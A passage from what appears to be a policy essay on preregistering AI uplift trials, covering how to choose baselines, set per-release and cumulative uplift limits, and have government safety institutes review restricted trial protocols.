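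Preregistration works less well for baselines than for most research choices, where researchers usually can't predict which analysis will favor them. A stronger baseline predictably gives a smaller uplift, so a company could register the previous model as its baseline before collecting any data and still be choosing it to get a convenient result.

The choice of baseline therefore has to follow a rule set before the model existed. A safety framework could set one limit on a single release's uplift over the best tools already available and another on the total rise since a fixed year, and require a company to meet both. The limit on the total would catch small uplifts that add up to a large one, while the separate limit on each release would keep a minor upgrade from looking reckless just because the total was already large.

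The registered plan for a trial should specify which tools and model versions the control group will have, which recorded result will serve as the fixed reference, and which limit applies to which comparison. It should also state what the researchers will do if the previous model changes or becomes unavailable during the study, since otherwise they could switch to a more favorable comparison partway through.

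Someone outside the company should check the plan. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for the full protocol to be public, but publishing the protocol for a trial about biological weapons could be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before any data collection. A reviewer could then ask the company to explain its choice of comparison while there is still time to add another control group.
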